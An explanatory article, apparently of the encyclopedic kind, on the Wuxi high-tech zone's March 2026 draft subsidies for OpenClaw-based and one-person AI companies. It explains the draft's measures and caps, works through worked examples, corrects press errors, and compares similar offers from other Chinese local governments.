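# Wuxi high-tech zone's March 2026 subsidies for businesses built on OpenClaw and other open-source AI agents

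## OpenClaw, one-person companies and Wuxi before March 2026

On 9 March 2026, the high-tech zone of Wuxi, a manufacturing city in Jiangsu province in eastern China, published a 12-point draft policy for people and companies building on OpenClaw and other open-source AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as reading files, sending messages and running programs. The draft proposed money, computing power, rent-free offices and living allowances. Several other Chinese local governments made similar offers around the same time, while national agencies warned about the software's security.

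OpenClaw was less than four months old when Wuxi high-tech zone offered the subsidies in March 2026, but the policy approach behind them was somewhat older. Jiangsu had been trying to attract very small AI businesses since the previous autumn, and a national programme had been pushing every level of government to get AI into use.

### How OpenClaw works

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the software in November 2025 and changed its name several times before settling on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It is free, anyone may read and alter its code, and it contains no AI model. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes it as a harness: the user picks a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw adds instructions for splitting a goal into subtasks, connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has done.

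Suppose a user wants last month's electricity bill found in the mailbox and the amount entered in a spreadsheet. *ClawMobile* (2026), a research paper on agents for smartphones, and OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation, give the same basic cycle:

1. The user types the request in an ordinary chat app. A background process called the Gateway receives it.
2. OpenClaw puts together a prompt from its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and sends it to the language model.
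3. The model returns a "tool call", which is a structured request for an action. Here it would be a search of the mailbox.
4. OpenClaw runs the search on the computer and adds the result to the conversation.
5. The longer conversation goes back to the model, which may return another tool call (open the attachment, then edit the spreadsheet). The loop normally stops when the model returns only text, and OpenClaw passes that text to the user as the reply.

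A run can go on for a long time without anyone watching. The default limit in the current documentation is 48 hours.

The model only produces text, so everything useful happens in step 4, with whatever permissions the user has granted. An agent can't answer email without access to the mailbox or tidy a folder it can't open. Gordon lists messaging apps, email and calendars among the usual connections, and phones and laptops linked to the Gateway can add their cameras, screen recordings and notifications. Most of the software's usefulness depends on this access, which also exposes users to the risks described in the security warnings of February and March.

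Skills are add-on packages that extend what the agent can do. Each is a folder containing a text file of instructions for a particular task and the tools that task needs. OpenClaw adds these instructions to the prompt. A small firm can therefore build a product on the agent without changing OpenClaw's own code, which partly explains why local officials saw a business opportunity in free software.

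### Why free software costs money to run

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Every pass through the loop sends the growing conversation to the model again, so in a ten-step task the user pays for the opening request about ten times, though many providers discount repeated text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* says an agent uses five to thirty times as many tokens as a chat conversation. It also gives figures of thousands of tokens for a chat and hundreds of thousands to millions for an agent task, which would be a factor of a hundred or more, so the multiplier is only a rough guide.

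Chinese models cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones, according to estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported by the Council on Foreign Relations. In Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026), Yang Fangxian, founder of the company 53AI, said two tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with an overseas one. That ratio of more than sixty to one is well outside OpenRouter's range and rests on one person's example.

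Users also need a machine to run OpenClaw, which has to be running to receive a message or start a scheduled job. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* gives them the choice of their own computer or a rented server. Many people preferred not to run an agent on their everyday laptop. The online store Tmall reported a 40 percent rise in computer sales in March as buyers set up dedicated machines, and Tencent, the company behind the WeChat messaging app, marketed a cloud version to developers and firms whose agents run around the clock. A computing subsidy, meaning public money or vouchers for part of the cost of the processors that train or run AI models, directly reduces these expenses.

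### The spread in China

OpenClaw first caught on among programmers and hobbyists. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. By early March OpenClaw was one of the fastest-growing projects in the history of GitHub, the site where developers share code, as Reuters reporter Baptista noted in *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*. Users in China called the software "lobster", after its logo, and called setting up an agent "raising a lobster".

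The big Chinese cloud companies had a reason to help, since each new agent uses rented computing power and tokens. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu all adopted OpenClaw or a variant of it within weeks. Tencent's installation day, the best-known scene of the craze, began as a session for employees. Zhong Yucheng of Tencent recounted in KrASIA's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition* that the cloud division gave staff several hundred free trial vouchers on 1 March, which were claimed in under 20 seconds. Colleagues then kept asking how to install OpenClaw, so the team planned the session for Friday 6 March and opened it to outsiders after others suggested it.

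On the day, engineers outside the Shenzhen headquarters set up OpenClaw for students, office workers and retirees. Gordon puts the queue at nearly 1,000 people, while Caixin Global's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026) reports more than 1,000 participants. Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app, began daily OpenClaw tutorials the same day. Freelancers were charging 500 yuan ($72) to install OpenClaw in people's homes, and some charged again to remove it. Within weeks, one Beijing programmer had built this sideline into a business with more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders.

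A queue is weak evidence of lasting use. A count by the security firm SecurityScorecard is somewhat better evidence. It found 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China in mid-March, against 48,900 in the United States. At about the same time, Tencent claimed more than 100,000 OpenClaw users on one of its cloud platforms, according to Jiemian's *Tencent unveils five OpenClaw agents in race to control AI interfaces*. The two figures count different things, and neither shows how many people were still using an agent for real work a month later.

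### One-person companies

Policy on what Chinese people call "one-person companies" predates OpenClaw, which Baptista credits with spawning them. Suzhou, the city next to Wuxi, held its first conference for AI one-person companies on 11 November 2025, about two weeks before Steinberger first published his code.

In Chinese policy, a one-person company, or OPC, is a business whose founder does the work of a team with the help of AI. It can involve more than one person. Huanqiu's *“一人公司”正在兴起,做什么业务,如何运营?*, an explainer from January 2026, describes a central founder with AI agents, a few assistants and outside contractors. One of its examples is He Shanshan, who runs a job-matching platform for students in Jiangsu. She is the only full-time employee and works with technical partners, part-timers and interns. In July 2026, Jiangsu adopted a definition in its rules that limits an OPC to 10 people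 "in principle".

The one-person limited liability company, a legal form with almost the same name, is a much broader category that covers companies with a single shareholder. China had more than 16 million of them registered by June 2025, or 27.4 percent of all enterprises, according to China Daily. Many have nothing to do with AI, so the figure is a poor guide to how many founders the new policies were meant for.

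By January 2026 those founders could already shop around:

- Suzhou Industrial Park, a development zone in Suzhou, issued measures in November 2025 for students and for graduates of the past five years who start a company there. After a review they could get at least 50,000 yuan, and outstanding projects up to 1 million.
- At the Suzhou conference the organisers launched a competition with a top prize of up to 300,000 yuan. Projects that set up in the city could receive support worth up to 4 million, as reported in the Jiangsu provincial government's *500 student innovators take center stage at Jiangsu AI conference* (2025).
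- Xuhui district in Shanghai offered free desks, up to 100,000 yuan in starting funds, and computing power that founders could use first and pay for later.
- Shenzhen announced vouchers for computing, models and training data, along with help with offices and housing.

Jiangsu's market regulator took a different approach in January 2026, with 12 measures unrelated to Wuxi's 12-point draft. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Provincial Market Regulation Administration Introduces 12 Measures* (2026) describes administrative help: a single window for business registration, bank accounts and tax; named officers to guide founders through licensing; quicker product testing; and closer monitoring of copied algorithms and datasets. The official summary gives no funding amounts. Jiangsu's *Jiangsu introduces 12 measures to support development of OPC* (2026) reports that the regulator would also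 explore counting software copyrights and platform sales records in credit assessments. That could help software founders borrow, since a software business with no property to pledge has trouble getting a bank loan.

There were doubts about one-person companies and subsidies for them before OpenClaw became involved. Huanqiu cites a website that tracks AI tools, where 1,481 of the 5,136 tools listed had closed, stopped operating or been acquired. Li Xiaolei, who heads a regional and industrial research institute in Guangdong, advised governments to provide one-person companies with firm orders, affordable computing and shared data "rather than simply subsidise" them.

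### The Wuxi high-tech zone

The Wuxi National Hi-tech District covers 220 square kilometres in the southeast of the city, on the border with Suzhou, and has 728,500 residents. China's cabinet, the State Council, approved it in 1992. Since February 2016 it has also been an ordinary urban district called Xinwu, according to China Daily's *About*, a page on the zone's official site. As a district, it has its own government budget, as every level of government in China does, and can spend from it to attract industry. In January 2026, staff at one of the zone's business parks were already helping founders apply for district subsidies.

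The zone is a rich district with many factories. China Daily's *Overview* gives its 2025 GDP as 271.97 billion yuan (about $40 billion) and lists microelectronics, high-end equipment and the Internet of Things (networked sensors and devices) among its main industries. Chips are its most nationally important industry, with output of over 170 billion yuan in 2024, a third of Jiangsu's total and nearly a ninth of China's, according to China Daily's *Wuxi National Hi-Tech District powers ahead in integrated circuits* (2025). Agents that can inspect parts or run a robot are more useful to such a district than another chat assistant, and the March draft offered its largest project sums for them.

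On 8 December 2025, the zone opened its own community for one-person companies in the Wuxi Artificial Intelligence Industrial Park, with two pilot sites, according to China Daily's *WND launches OPC community* (2025). Nuancun Digital Nomad Village combines apartments and shared workspaces in a scenic setting. Magic Cube Space is more industrial and uses computing power from a collaboration between the city and the AI company iFlytek.

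By mid-January, Magic Cube Space had its first tenants, in fields from data security to drones and custom chip design. China Daily's *OPC community opens new path for AI-powered entrepreneurship in WND* (2026) describes furnished offices, help with registration and accounting, and monthly meetings between founders and possible customers. Larger companies in the park's supply chain bring technical problems they want solved, which can lead to paid orders. This is close to what Li recommended, but the report comes from the zone's own publicity and gives no figures for orders.

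### How a local subsidy comes about

In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), addressed to all provincial governments and ministries. They call for faster adoption of AI in almost every industry up to 2035 and particularly emphasize open-source AI. An official summary, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), includes a 2027 target for the spread of AI agents.

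Provincial and city governments then wrote their own versions. Jiangsu's AI Plus action plan explicitly backs one-person companies, and Wuxi began a programme in 2025 to become an "AI+ benchmark city". When OpenClaw took off, a district official could cite both the national slogan and the provincial plan, and neighbouring governments were already competing for such businesses. The Council on Foreign Relations describes local governments competing to show their support for priority technologies. All the draft OpenClaw policies that Baptista covered in March carried the AI Plus label.

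A local measure usually starts as a draft that the responsible office publishes for comment from companies and residents. The office may then adopt, change or drop it, and nobody can claim anything under it until it is adopted. In the drafting note (*起草说明*) to a draft for one-person companies in Beijing's sub-centre, a new administrative hub in the east of the capital, officials explain that they set the amounts by reference to the area's existing industrial policies and the standards of "advanced regions". If other places work the same way, and it seems likely that many do, one generous district can lead others to offer more.

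Once adopted, the proposal becomes a rule that applies for a set period. For example, Shanghai's Lin-gang Special Area (2026) released measures for one-person companies on 25 March that run for three years. The office in charge then usually invites applications, checks which firms qualify, sometimes with a panel of experts, and pays the successful ones. Officials keep a good deal of discretion at this stage through conditions such as "after review".

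Most of the sums are caps on what one applicant can receive, so an applicant may get less. Under the sub-centre's draft, the Beijing municipal government's *关于北京城市副中心支持数智创新OPC创新发展的若干措施*, a company with notable results could recover at most 30 percent of its spending on computing services, up to 500,000 yuan a year. A founder with a 100,000-yuan computing bill would get no more than 30,000 yuan. To reach the cap, the company would have to spend about 1.67 million yuan a year, a large sum for a business with one full-time employee.

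## What Wuxi offered on 9 March 2026

The zone released its draft on Monday 9 March, two days after Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published a similar one. Its full title, *关于支持OpenClaw等开源社区项目与OPC社区融合发展的若干措施(征求意见稿)*, means roughly "Measures for the joint development of OpenClaw and similar open-source projects with OPC communities (draft for comment)". The Chinese press called it the "12 rules for raising AI lobsters". ChainCatcher's *Wuxi High-tech Zone in Jiangsu Province released 12 guidelines for "breeding crayfish"* (2026), published at 14:21 that day, mentioned subsidies of up to 5 million yuan (about $723,000) in its headline, a figure that most later reports repeated.

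OpenClaw is only an example in the title, so work on other open-source software could qualify too. The OPC communities are sites like the two the zone opened in December, so it was offering founders space in premises it already had as well as money. China's legislature was in session at the time, and CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers* describes the local drafts as a direct response to the government work report, which this year mentioned AI agents for the first time.

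Nobody could claim anything yet. As Zhang reported in *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*, the measures were open for public feedback. The state news agency Xinhua compiled a detailed summary, partly from Wuxi Daily and the zone's own news channel, which Huanqiu carried on 11 March. It lists these funding and talent measures:

| Measure | Who could qualify | Basis for the amount | Cap |
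|---|---|---|---|
| Free deployment | Local cloud platforms that offer free OpenClaw deployment and development toolkits | Full subsidy | 1 million yuan |
| Computing | Organisations using the zone's computing platforms for research and development | Actual costs, no percentage given | 300,000 yuan a year |
| Data labelling | Buyers of labelling services | No percentage given | 500,000 yuan |
| Data purchase | Buyers of data | No percentage given | 100,000 yuan |
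| Industrial models | Developers of nationally registered models for inspection or maintenance | Fixed award | 500,000 yuan |
| Key technologies | Projects using open-source tools for robots, automated inspection and the like | No percentage given | 5 million yuan |
| "AI + manufacturing" laboratories | Leading manufacturers that head open-source laboratories and set standards | No percentage given | 1 million yuan |
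| Demonstration projects | Projects that win an annual selection | 20% of the company's purchases of relevant technology and products | 2 million yuan |
| Start-up offices | Start-up projects | No rent | 3 years |
| Larger offices | Fast-growing companies | Rent subsidy, no percentage given | 5 years, 3,000 square metres a year |
| Living allowance | Outstanding OpenClaw contributors starting a business in the zone for the first time | No scale given | 120,000 yuan |

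The rest of the draft deals with security conditions and help for companies selling abroad.

### Deployment, computing and data

Under the offer to cloud platforms, a local platform would open an "OpenClaw service area", install the agent and supply development toolkits free of charge, and the zone would presumably refund the cost. The subsidy is "full" only up to the cap of 1 million yuan, so a platform that spent 1.5 million could recover two thirds. Freelancers charged 500 yuan for a home installation, and at that price 1 million yuan would cover 2,000 installations. Setting up an agent on a cloud server should cost less, so the number could be higher.

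Users would get a working agent this way, but they would still have to run it, which may be harder. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reported in early April that many people had already become less enthusiastic, because a local agent often took too much time, money and skill for people without a technical background.

The computing subsidy comes closer than any other measure to covering running costs, but applicants have to use a computing platform inside the zone, and use it for research and development. Huanqiu presents the subsidy as help for people who need computing power to train algorithms. Most OpenClaw users buy tokens from a model company, whose processors may be anywhere, rather than train anything themselves. The routine work of an agent that answers customers' messages all day would also be hard to classify as research.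 So a typical one-person company's largest AI bill might not qualify. It is unclear whether the zone would accept tokens supplied by a local platform.

The restriction makes more sense from the zone's perspective, because a founder would have to spend the money with a computing platform in the district. The subsidy would then support both the founder's business and the platform.

The amount a developer must spend to reach the cap also depends on the missing percentage. It would be 300,000 yuan a year with a full refund, but 1 million yuan at the Beijing sub-centre's 30 percent.

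Labelling means marking up examples so that a model can learn from them, such as outlining scratches in thousands of photographs of metal parts. The cap for labelling is five times the cap for buying data. One likely reason is that a factory can't buy pictures of defects in its own products, so it has to collect them and hire people to label them. A founder who only writes Skills for OpenClaw would seldom need labelled data, so this measure also seems to suit industrial projects best.

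### Awards for factories and robots

The 500,000 yuan for industrial models is the only cash award in the summary with a fixed amount. To earn it, a developer would need a "vertical" model, one made for a particular industry. The two examples are models that check product quality and those that predict when a machine will need repair. The developer would also have to register the model at the national level, a step that Cang (2026), in *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project*, calls national approval. Since the award would follow registration, it would do little to finance training.

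The widely reported 5 million yuan is offered under only one measure, for projects that use OpenClaw or other open-source tools to achieve "key technologies". The measure lists embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical machine such as a robot) and automated quality inspection as examples, but its wording allows others.

In a robot, OpenClaw would more plausibly plan the work than control the motors directly, because each pass through the agent's loop waits for a reply from a language model, which is probably too slow to keep a moving arm steady. The agent could read an order, choose the steps and call other software that controls the motors. On an inspection line, it might collect camera images, send them to an inspection model and write a report on the faulty parts. The published summaries give no minimum for OpenClaw's share of the work, and other open-source tools also count,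 so a robotics company could perhaps qualify with a very small role for the agent.

An earlier city draft on the software industry also normally capped funding for research on core technologies at 5 million yuan, though exceptionally important projects could get more. Officials would choose the best projects and sort them into tiers. If the zone worked the same way, most successful applicants would get less than 5 million.

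That city draft also capped support for promising open-source projects at 10 percent of direct investment, up to 1 million yuan, so a company would have to invest 10 million to get the full amount. The zone offered the same 1 million for joint "AI + manufacturing" laboratories, but reports disagree about who could get it. According to Huanqiu, it was for leading manufacturers that head a laboratory and set open-source standards. CnTechPost and Cang describe it as a reward for leading the development of open-source frameworks or setting industry standards. A software firm could do that without owning a factory, so whether it could apply would depend on the exact wording.

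The zone would select demonstration projects every year and refund 20 percent of what each winning company had spent on the relevant technology and products. This could help small developers indirectly, since a factory that might get a refund may be more willing to buy from an unknown supplier.

But the discount might not be enough. Fang (2026), a professor at the business school CEIBS, finds in *China's OpenClaw craze* that most traditional enterprises are still waiting to see, because they lack skilled staff and have trouble fitting the technology into their existing systems. Fang also cites a figure that 38 percent of enterprises name scarce AI talent as their biggest obstacle. Refunding a fifth of the price doesn't address either problem, except perhaps by paying for outside help.

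The caps on these four industrial measures total 8.5 million yuan, compared with 1.9 million for deployment, computing and data. The caps show which individual projects officials most wanted to attract. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, likewise calls Wuxi's support "more targeted" than that of other districts. However, the caps are a poor guide to total spending, because a hundred developers with the full computing subsidy would cost six times as much as one top robotics award.

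A developer whose agent sorts email or prepares invoices would not obviously qualify for most of the larger sums. The demonstration scheme may be an exception, since the summary doesn't limit it to factories. The developer could still apply for a free office, and perhaps for computing.

This preference is defensible. The zone has many factories that could use the results, and Fang thinks that for most individuals "raising lobsters" is still mainly entertainment and experiment. But the measures are titled as support for one-person companies, and few people build industrial robots alone. The policy works best if solo founders supply software to larger manufacturers, which the zone's existing community was already trying to arrange.

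### Offices and living allowances

Start-up projects could have a rent-free office for up to three years. Cang and Zhang describe this as an offer to one-person companies, while Huanqiu refers only to start-up projects. None of them gives a staff limit, so in March a founder with a dozen employees could not have told from these reports whether the business was small enough to qualify. Jiangsu's measures of July 2026 set a limit of 10 people.

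The office would probably be the most useful part of the draft for many solo founders, because it requires neither large upfront spending nor a technical breakthrough. Its cash value depends on its size and location, which the summaries don't include.

Fast-growing companies could get a rent subsidy for up to five years on at most 3,000 square metres a year. At 10 square metres a desk, that is room for 300 people, so the offer is clearly meant for businesses much larger than one person. It is probably intended to stop successful start-ups from moving away when their free rent ends. The summaries don't include the share of rent covered or the growth rate a company would need.

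The living allowance of up to 120,000 yuan is for outstanding contributors to the OpenClaw open-source community who come to the zone to start a business for the first time. In the Chinese wording, "first" seems to apply to coming to the zone. On that reading, a developer who had founded two companies in Shanghai could qualify, but someone already running a business in the zone could not. It is also unclear what makes a contributor "outstanding". Candidates might cite code accepted by the project's maintainers, popular Skills or help they gave other users, and officials would have to decide how to compare them.

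### Two worked examples

A solo developer might move to the zone to build an inspection agent and, in one year, spend 400,000 yuan on computing at a local platform, 200,000 on labelling and 60,000 on data. This example assumes that the zone refunds eligible costs in full up to each cap, lets the developer combine the measures and grants the full living allowance.

| Item | Spending (yuan) | Cap (yuan) | Most the developer could receive (yuan) |
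|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 400,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Labelling | 200,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Data | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Living allowance | none required | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 660,000 | | 680,000 |

The total of 680,000 yuan is less than a seventh of the headline figure. It is slightly more than the developer's bills because it includes a living allowance that doesn't depend on them. A developer who wasn't an outstanding OpenClaw contributor would get at most 560,000 yuan.

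These assumptions are generous. Suppose instead that the zone refunded 30 percent of computing costs, as in the Beijing sub-centre's draft, and 50 percent of labelling and data costs. The Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* proposed the 50 percent rate for data services. The developer would then receive 120,000 yuan for computing, 100,000 for labelling and 30,000 for data. With the full allowance, the total would be 370,000 yuan, a little over half of the first result. If the zone allowed only one award per applicant, the most the developer could receive would be 300,000 yuan.

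Few solo founders have 660,000 yuan to spend. Recipients of a subsidy based on actual costs normally pay the bill first and apply afterwards, so the developer would need savings, a loan or an investor.

The second example is a manufacturer that buys agent technology for 6 million yuan and wins a place among the demonstration projects. The formula is simple:

subsidy = 20% of eligible purchases, or 2 million yuan, whichever is lower

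The manufacturer would get 1.2 million yuan and pay the other 4.8 million. The subsidy reaches its cap of 2 million yuan when purchases total 10 million, so a company that spent 15 million would still get 2 million, or about 13 percent of what it spent. A company that the judges did not select would get nothing.

The size of the subsidy depends heavily on what counts as "relevant technology and products". An automated inspection line includes cameras, lighting, conveyor belts and computers as well as software. If officials accepted only 1 million yuan of the 6 million spent, the subsidy would fall to 200,000 yuan.

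### What the published summaries leave open

The most important missing detail is the total budget. A fund of 10 million yuan, for example, could cover two top awards for key technologies or the full annual computing subsidy for 33 developers. Without that figure, applicants can't estimate their chance of getting close to the maximum amounts, and outsiders can't tell whether the zone was planning a large programme or a few showcase projects.

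The draft also lacks selection criteria, so officials would have to decide which technologies are "key", which manufacturers are "leading" and which companies are growing fast. They may have deliberately left the criteria for the later call for applications, but it is hard for companies to comment on the draft without a specific threshold to object to, say 30 percent annual growth.

The summaries also give only one percentage for Wuxi, 20 percent for demonstration projects. Longgang's official text is more specific, with 50 percent for data services and up to 40 percent of the total cost of an agent project.

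Manufacturers in particular would gain much more if one applicant could combine awards. A company that received the maximum for key technologies, a demonstration project, a laboratory, an industrial model, computing, labelling and data would get 9.4 million yuan, nearly twice the headline figure. Under Longgang's draft, an applicant who qualified twice for overlapping support would get only the higher sum. Huanqiu reports no such rule for Wuxi.

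The city's existing practice suggests the zone would have set some limit. The Wuxi Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's 2025 industrial funding notice, *关于发布2025年度无锡市工业转型升级资金项目指南及组织项目申报的通知*, bars projects that have already received money from higher levels of government or similar city funds. For awards that require only an eligibility check, a company can receive support for at most five projects and 5 million yuan a year. For awards that go through competitive review, the limit is two projects a year. These rules did not apply to the zone's draft because they cover a different fund, but officials in the same city might well have borrowed them.

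The reports give no closing date for comments and no start date for the measures. A founder choosing between cities in March would therefore not have known whether that month's bills could qualify for subsidies.

### Errors in reports of the draft

Many reports wrongly described the 5 million yuan as a general grant. Chinascope's *Open-Source AI “OpenClaw” Goes Viral in China* (2026) describes packages from Shenzhen and Wuxi with subsidies of up to 5 million yuan for development related to OpenClaw, but omits the link to manufacturing. The AI-generated digest beside Caixin Global's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) makes the same omission and describes Wuxi as "providing" the subsidies, as if they were already in force. Caixin's reporters correctly called them draft measures. Baptista gets both points right and reports "up to 5 million yuan" for projects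 that apply OpenClaw to technologies such as robots and automated inspection.

Fang makes a more serious mistake by describing the 5 million yuan as computing subsidies. The zone capped those at 300,000 yuan a year, so a founder who read the article might have expected almost 17 times as much help with computing costs as the zone offered.

Other errors come from shortening:

- **Computing:** Zhang reports that one-person company projects could receive up to 300,000 yuan a year, without mentioning that the money was for computing. CnTechPost includes that condition. Both write of projects, whereas the cap in the Chinese summary applies to each organisation, so a company with three projects would still have a single limit of 300,000.
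- **Demonstration projects:** Zhang gives the maximum of 2 million yuan but not the 20 percent rate. Readers could take it for a prize, when a company would have to buy 10 million yuan of technology to get it.
- **Industrial models:** Cang and Zhang both tie the 500,000-yuan award to OpenClaw. The Chinese summary refers to "various open-source tools", so a developer could apparently earn it without using OpenClaw at all.
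- **Living allowance:** Cang's version is for first-time entrepreneurs in the zone's OpenClaw community. Zhang's is for first-time entrepreneurs who make outstanding contributions in the district. In the Chinese summary the contribution is to the OpenClaw open-source community, which has members far outside Wuxi.

Changshu, a city under Suzhou, published its own draft in the same few days, offering up to 6 million yuan in combined support to one-person companies that won places in official talent programmes. The two cities' measures are easy to mix up because Huanqiu prints Changshu's directly after Wuxi's, and both titles mention OpenClaw and open-source communities.

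The dollar figures differ because the reports use different exchange rates. Baptista converts 5 million yuan to $690,000, CnTechPost to $722,990 and Cang to $726,120. CnTechPost states its rate, 6.9158 yuan to the dollar. Cang's figure implies nearly the same rate, and Baptista's implies about 7.25.

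## Similar offers by other local governments in March 2026

Between 7 and 16 March 2026, at least seven local governments and business parks besides Wuxi made offers that named OpenClaw. Qianhai, a development zone in Shenzhen, also made one in an undated text. Press counts are slightly lower. Cheng counts six districts within a week, including Wuxi, and The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies* repeats the South China Morning Post's count of at least seven local governments.

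| Place | Made public | Status in March | Largest sum (yuan) | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 7 March | Draft for comment | 10 million | Equity investment |
| Changshu, under Suzhou | 9 March, evening | Draft for comment | 6 million | Combined support for projects chosen in talent programmes |
| Hefei high-tech zone, Anhui | 10 March | Draft for comment | 10 million | Computing vouchers; separately, start-up funding of the same size |
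| Qixia, Nanjing | By 11 March | Reports differ (draft or issued) | 1 million per project | Subsidy for 20% of research spending |
| Jiangning, Nanjing | By 11 March | Announced by one start-up community | 2 million a year | Computing vouchers for up to 30% of the bill |
| Xiaoshan, Hangzhou | By 16 March | Draft | 50 million in total | Fund, with no reported limit per company |
| West Taihu, Changzhou | By 16 March | Unclear | 10 million per project | Support from a fund of 100 million |
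| Qianhai, Shenzhen | Undated | Not marked as a draft | None stated | Free services |

### Who was first

Longgang district in Shenzhen made the first offer, publishing its draft on Saturday 7 March, the day after Tencent held an installation session elsewhere in the city. Coinlive gives the public comment period as 7 March to 6 April. Zhang dates both the Longgang and Wuxi announcements to Monday 9 March, but that date is correct only for Wuxi.

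Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* and a Huanqiu article on Hefei's AI industry both date Hefei's draft to 10 March. One report gives 6 March, which would put Hefei a day ahead of Longgang, but that is probably a mistake, since Caixin Global and Cheng also put Longgang first.

Changshu announced plans for similar support within hours of Wuxi. GMT8 Press's *Changshu plans to support "one-person companies" with up to 6 million yuan* (2026) attributes the news to a post by the city's press office on the evening of 9 March.

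### Longgang's ten measures

Longgang is the home of Huawei, and in 2025 it set up China's first AI and robotics bureau, according to Reuters' *China Tech Hubs Fund Super-Efficient One-Person Companies Using OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The bureau's draft opens with free deployment, as Wuxi's does, but it offers much more to ordinary companies that want to use an agent. The Longgang District government's text includes:

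- up to 2 million yuan for developers who contribute key code to major international communities, publish Skills for the district's strong industries, or connect agents to robots and similar devices
- "digital employee vouchers" for companies that buy or build an OpenClaw system, worth up to 40 percent of the project's total cost and at most 2 million yuan a year
- 30 percent off the price of a "lobster box", a storage device that runs an agent out of the box
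- an award of 30 percent of costs, up to 1 million yuan, for the best OpenClaw applications each year
- up to half the cost of an industry-leading demonstration project, with a cap of 4 million yuan
- three months of free computing for companies that join a recognised OPC community, and up to two months' free lodging for those new to the district
- up to 4 million yuan a year for the organisations that run those communities.

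The 10 million yuan that most reports led with is an equity investment. District funds would buy shares in very young companies, preferably ones with young founders. A fund that put 10 million yuan into a company worth 40 million before the deal would own a fifth of it afterwards. Fortune (2026) called this money "grants", which would not require founders to give up shares. Reuters combined "subsidies and financing" in one figure. The Longgang District government's English summary, *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026), correctly calls the 10 million yuan equity investment.

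That summary, however, leaves out a restriction on the subsidy for solo start-ups, which covers 30 percent of their use of large models, up to 1 million yuan a year. Under the Chinese text, only companies that use leading Chinese multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) to generate content are eligible. A founder making short films could qualify, but one using an agent to collect unpaid invoices probably could not.

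Cheng's figure of up to 20 million yuan per company is larger than any single offer. It may come from adding up six of Longgang's caps for companies, which total exactly 20 million yuan, including equity. Few companies would qualify for all six, even without the draft's rule against overlapping support.

On 14 March, before the consultation ended, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with the AI company Moonshot, whose engineers installed the software for visitors free of charge, according to Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*.

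### The other packages

Hefei's headline figure is also 10 million yuan, but reports disagree about what it covers. Jiemian News describes a total that includes computing vouchers and data subsidies, and Cheng also includes equity support. Huanqiu's more detailed report lists two separate offers of up to 10 million yuan each, one for computing vouchers and the other for tiered start-up funding for companies founded by "high-level talent". It also lists vouchers of up to 1 million yuan for training text and 2 million for using models.

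None of the reports gives the share of a bill that Hefei's vouchers would cover. If they covered 30 percent, a company would need to spend over 33 million yuan to use a 10-million-yuan voucher, which hardly any one-person company would do. The zone has more than 1,500 AI companies, including iFlytek, and the top amount makes more sense for businesses that train models.

Changshu tied its largest offer to official talent programmes, and contest winners could enter the city's own programme directly. Huanqiu's summary also lists up to 3 million yuan for platforms that install OpenClaw and train users, and up to 2 million yuan for a qualified person buying a home. New founders would get 30 days of free office space, lodging and meals, plus subsidised high-speed train travel to Shanghai. The train subsidy suggests that Changshu hoped to attract people whose customers or families would stay in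 Shanghai.

Nanjing had two offers. According to GMT8 Press' *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026), Qixia would refund 20 percent of research spending on projects that reach practical use, up to 1 million yuan per project. It would also give companies in its OPC community free computing and help with the fees that Chinese model companies charge. The help with model fees is closer to a typical agent user's main running cost than Wuxi's computing subsidy is. The "Lobster Six Rules" in Jiangning came from a single start-up community in an economic development zone. Their computing vouchers cover up to 30 percent of a contract, so a user would reach the annual cap of 2 million yuan with a bill of about 6.7 million.

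China Securities Journal's *一级市场投资人寻找中国版“龙虾”* (2026) reported that West Taihu and Xiaoshan set up funds. The fund sizes allow an estimate of how many companies could benefit, which Wuxi's caps do not. West Taihu's 100 million yuan would cover ten projects at the maximum of 10 million yuan each. Xiaoshan's fund is 50 million yuan, and the district also offered 100 units of housing. The Decoder reported different figures for Changzhou, where West Taihu is located: about $700,000, plus $280,000 for computing. These may be direct subsidies separate from the fund, but neither report explains the difference.

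Qianhai offered OPC teams very little cash. Its official *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* describes a shared computing pool and a platform for deploying OpenClaw and calling several large models, free for up to three months. Teams could also rent subsidised flats of around 50 square metres per person, for at most three people. Banks that lend to these teams could recover part of their losses on bad loans, which may help founders who can't pay upfront and claim a subsidy later.

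### The same project in four places

Four of the packages refund a percentage of what a company spends on an agent project, which makes them directly comparable. If a manufacturer spent 6 million yuan on a project and all of it qualified, Longgang's 40 percent refund would come to 2.4 million yuan, but its cap reduces that to 2 million.

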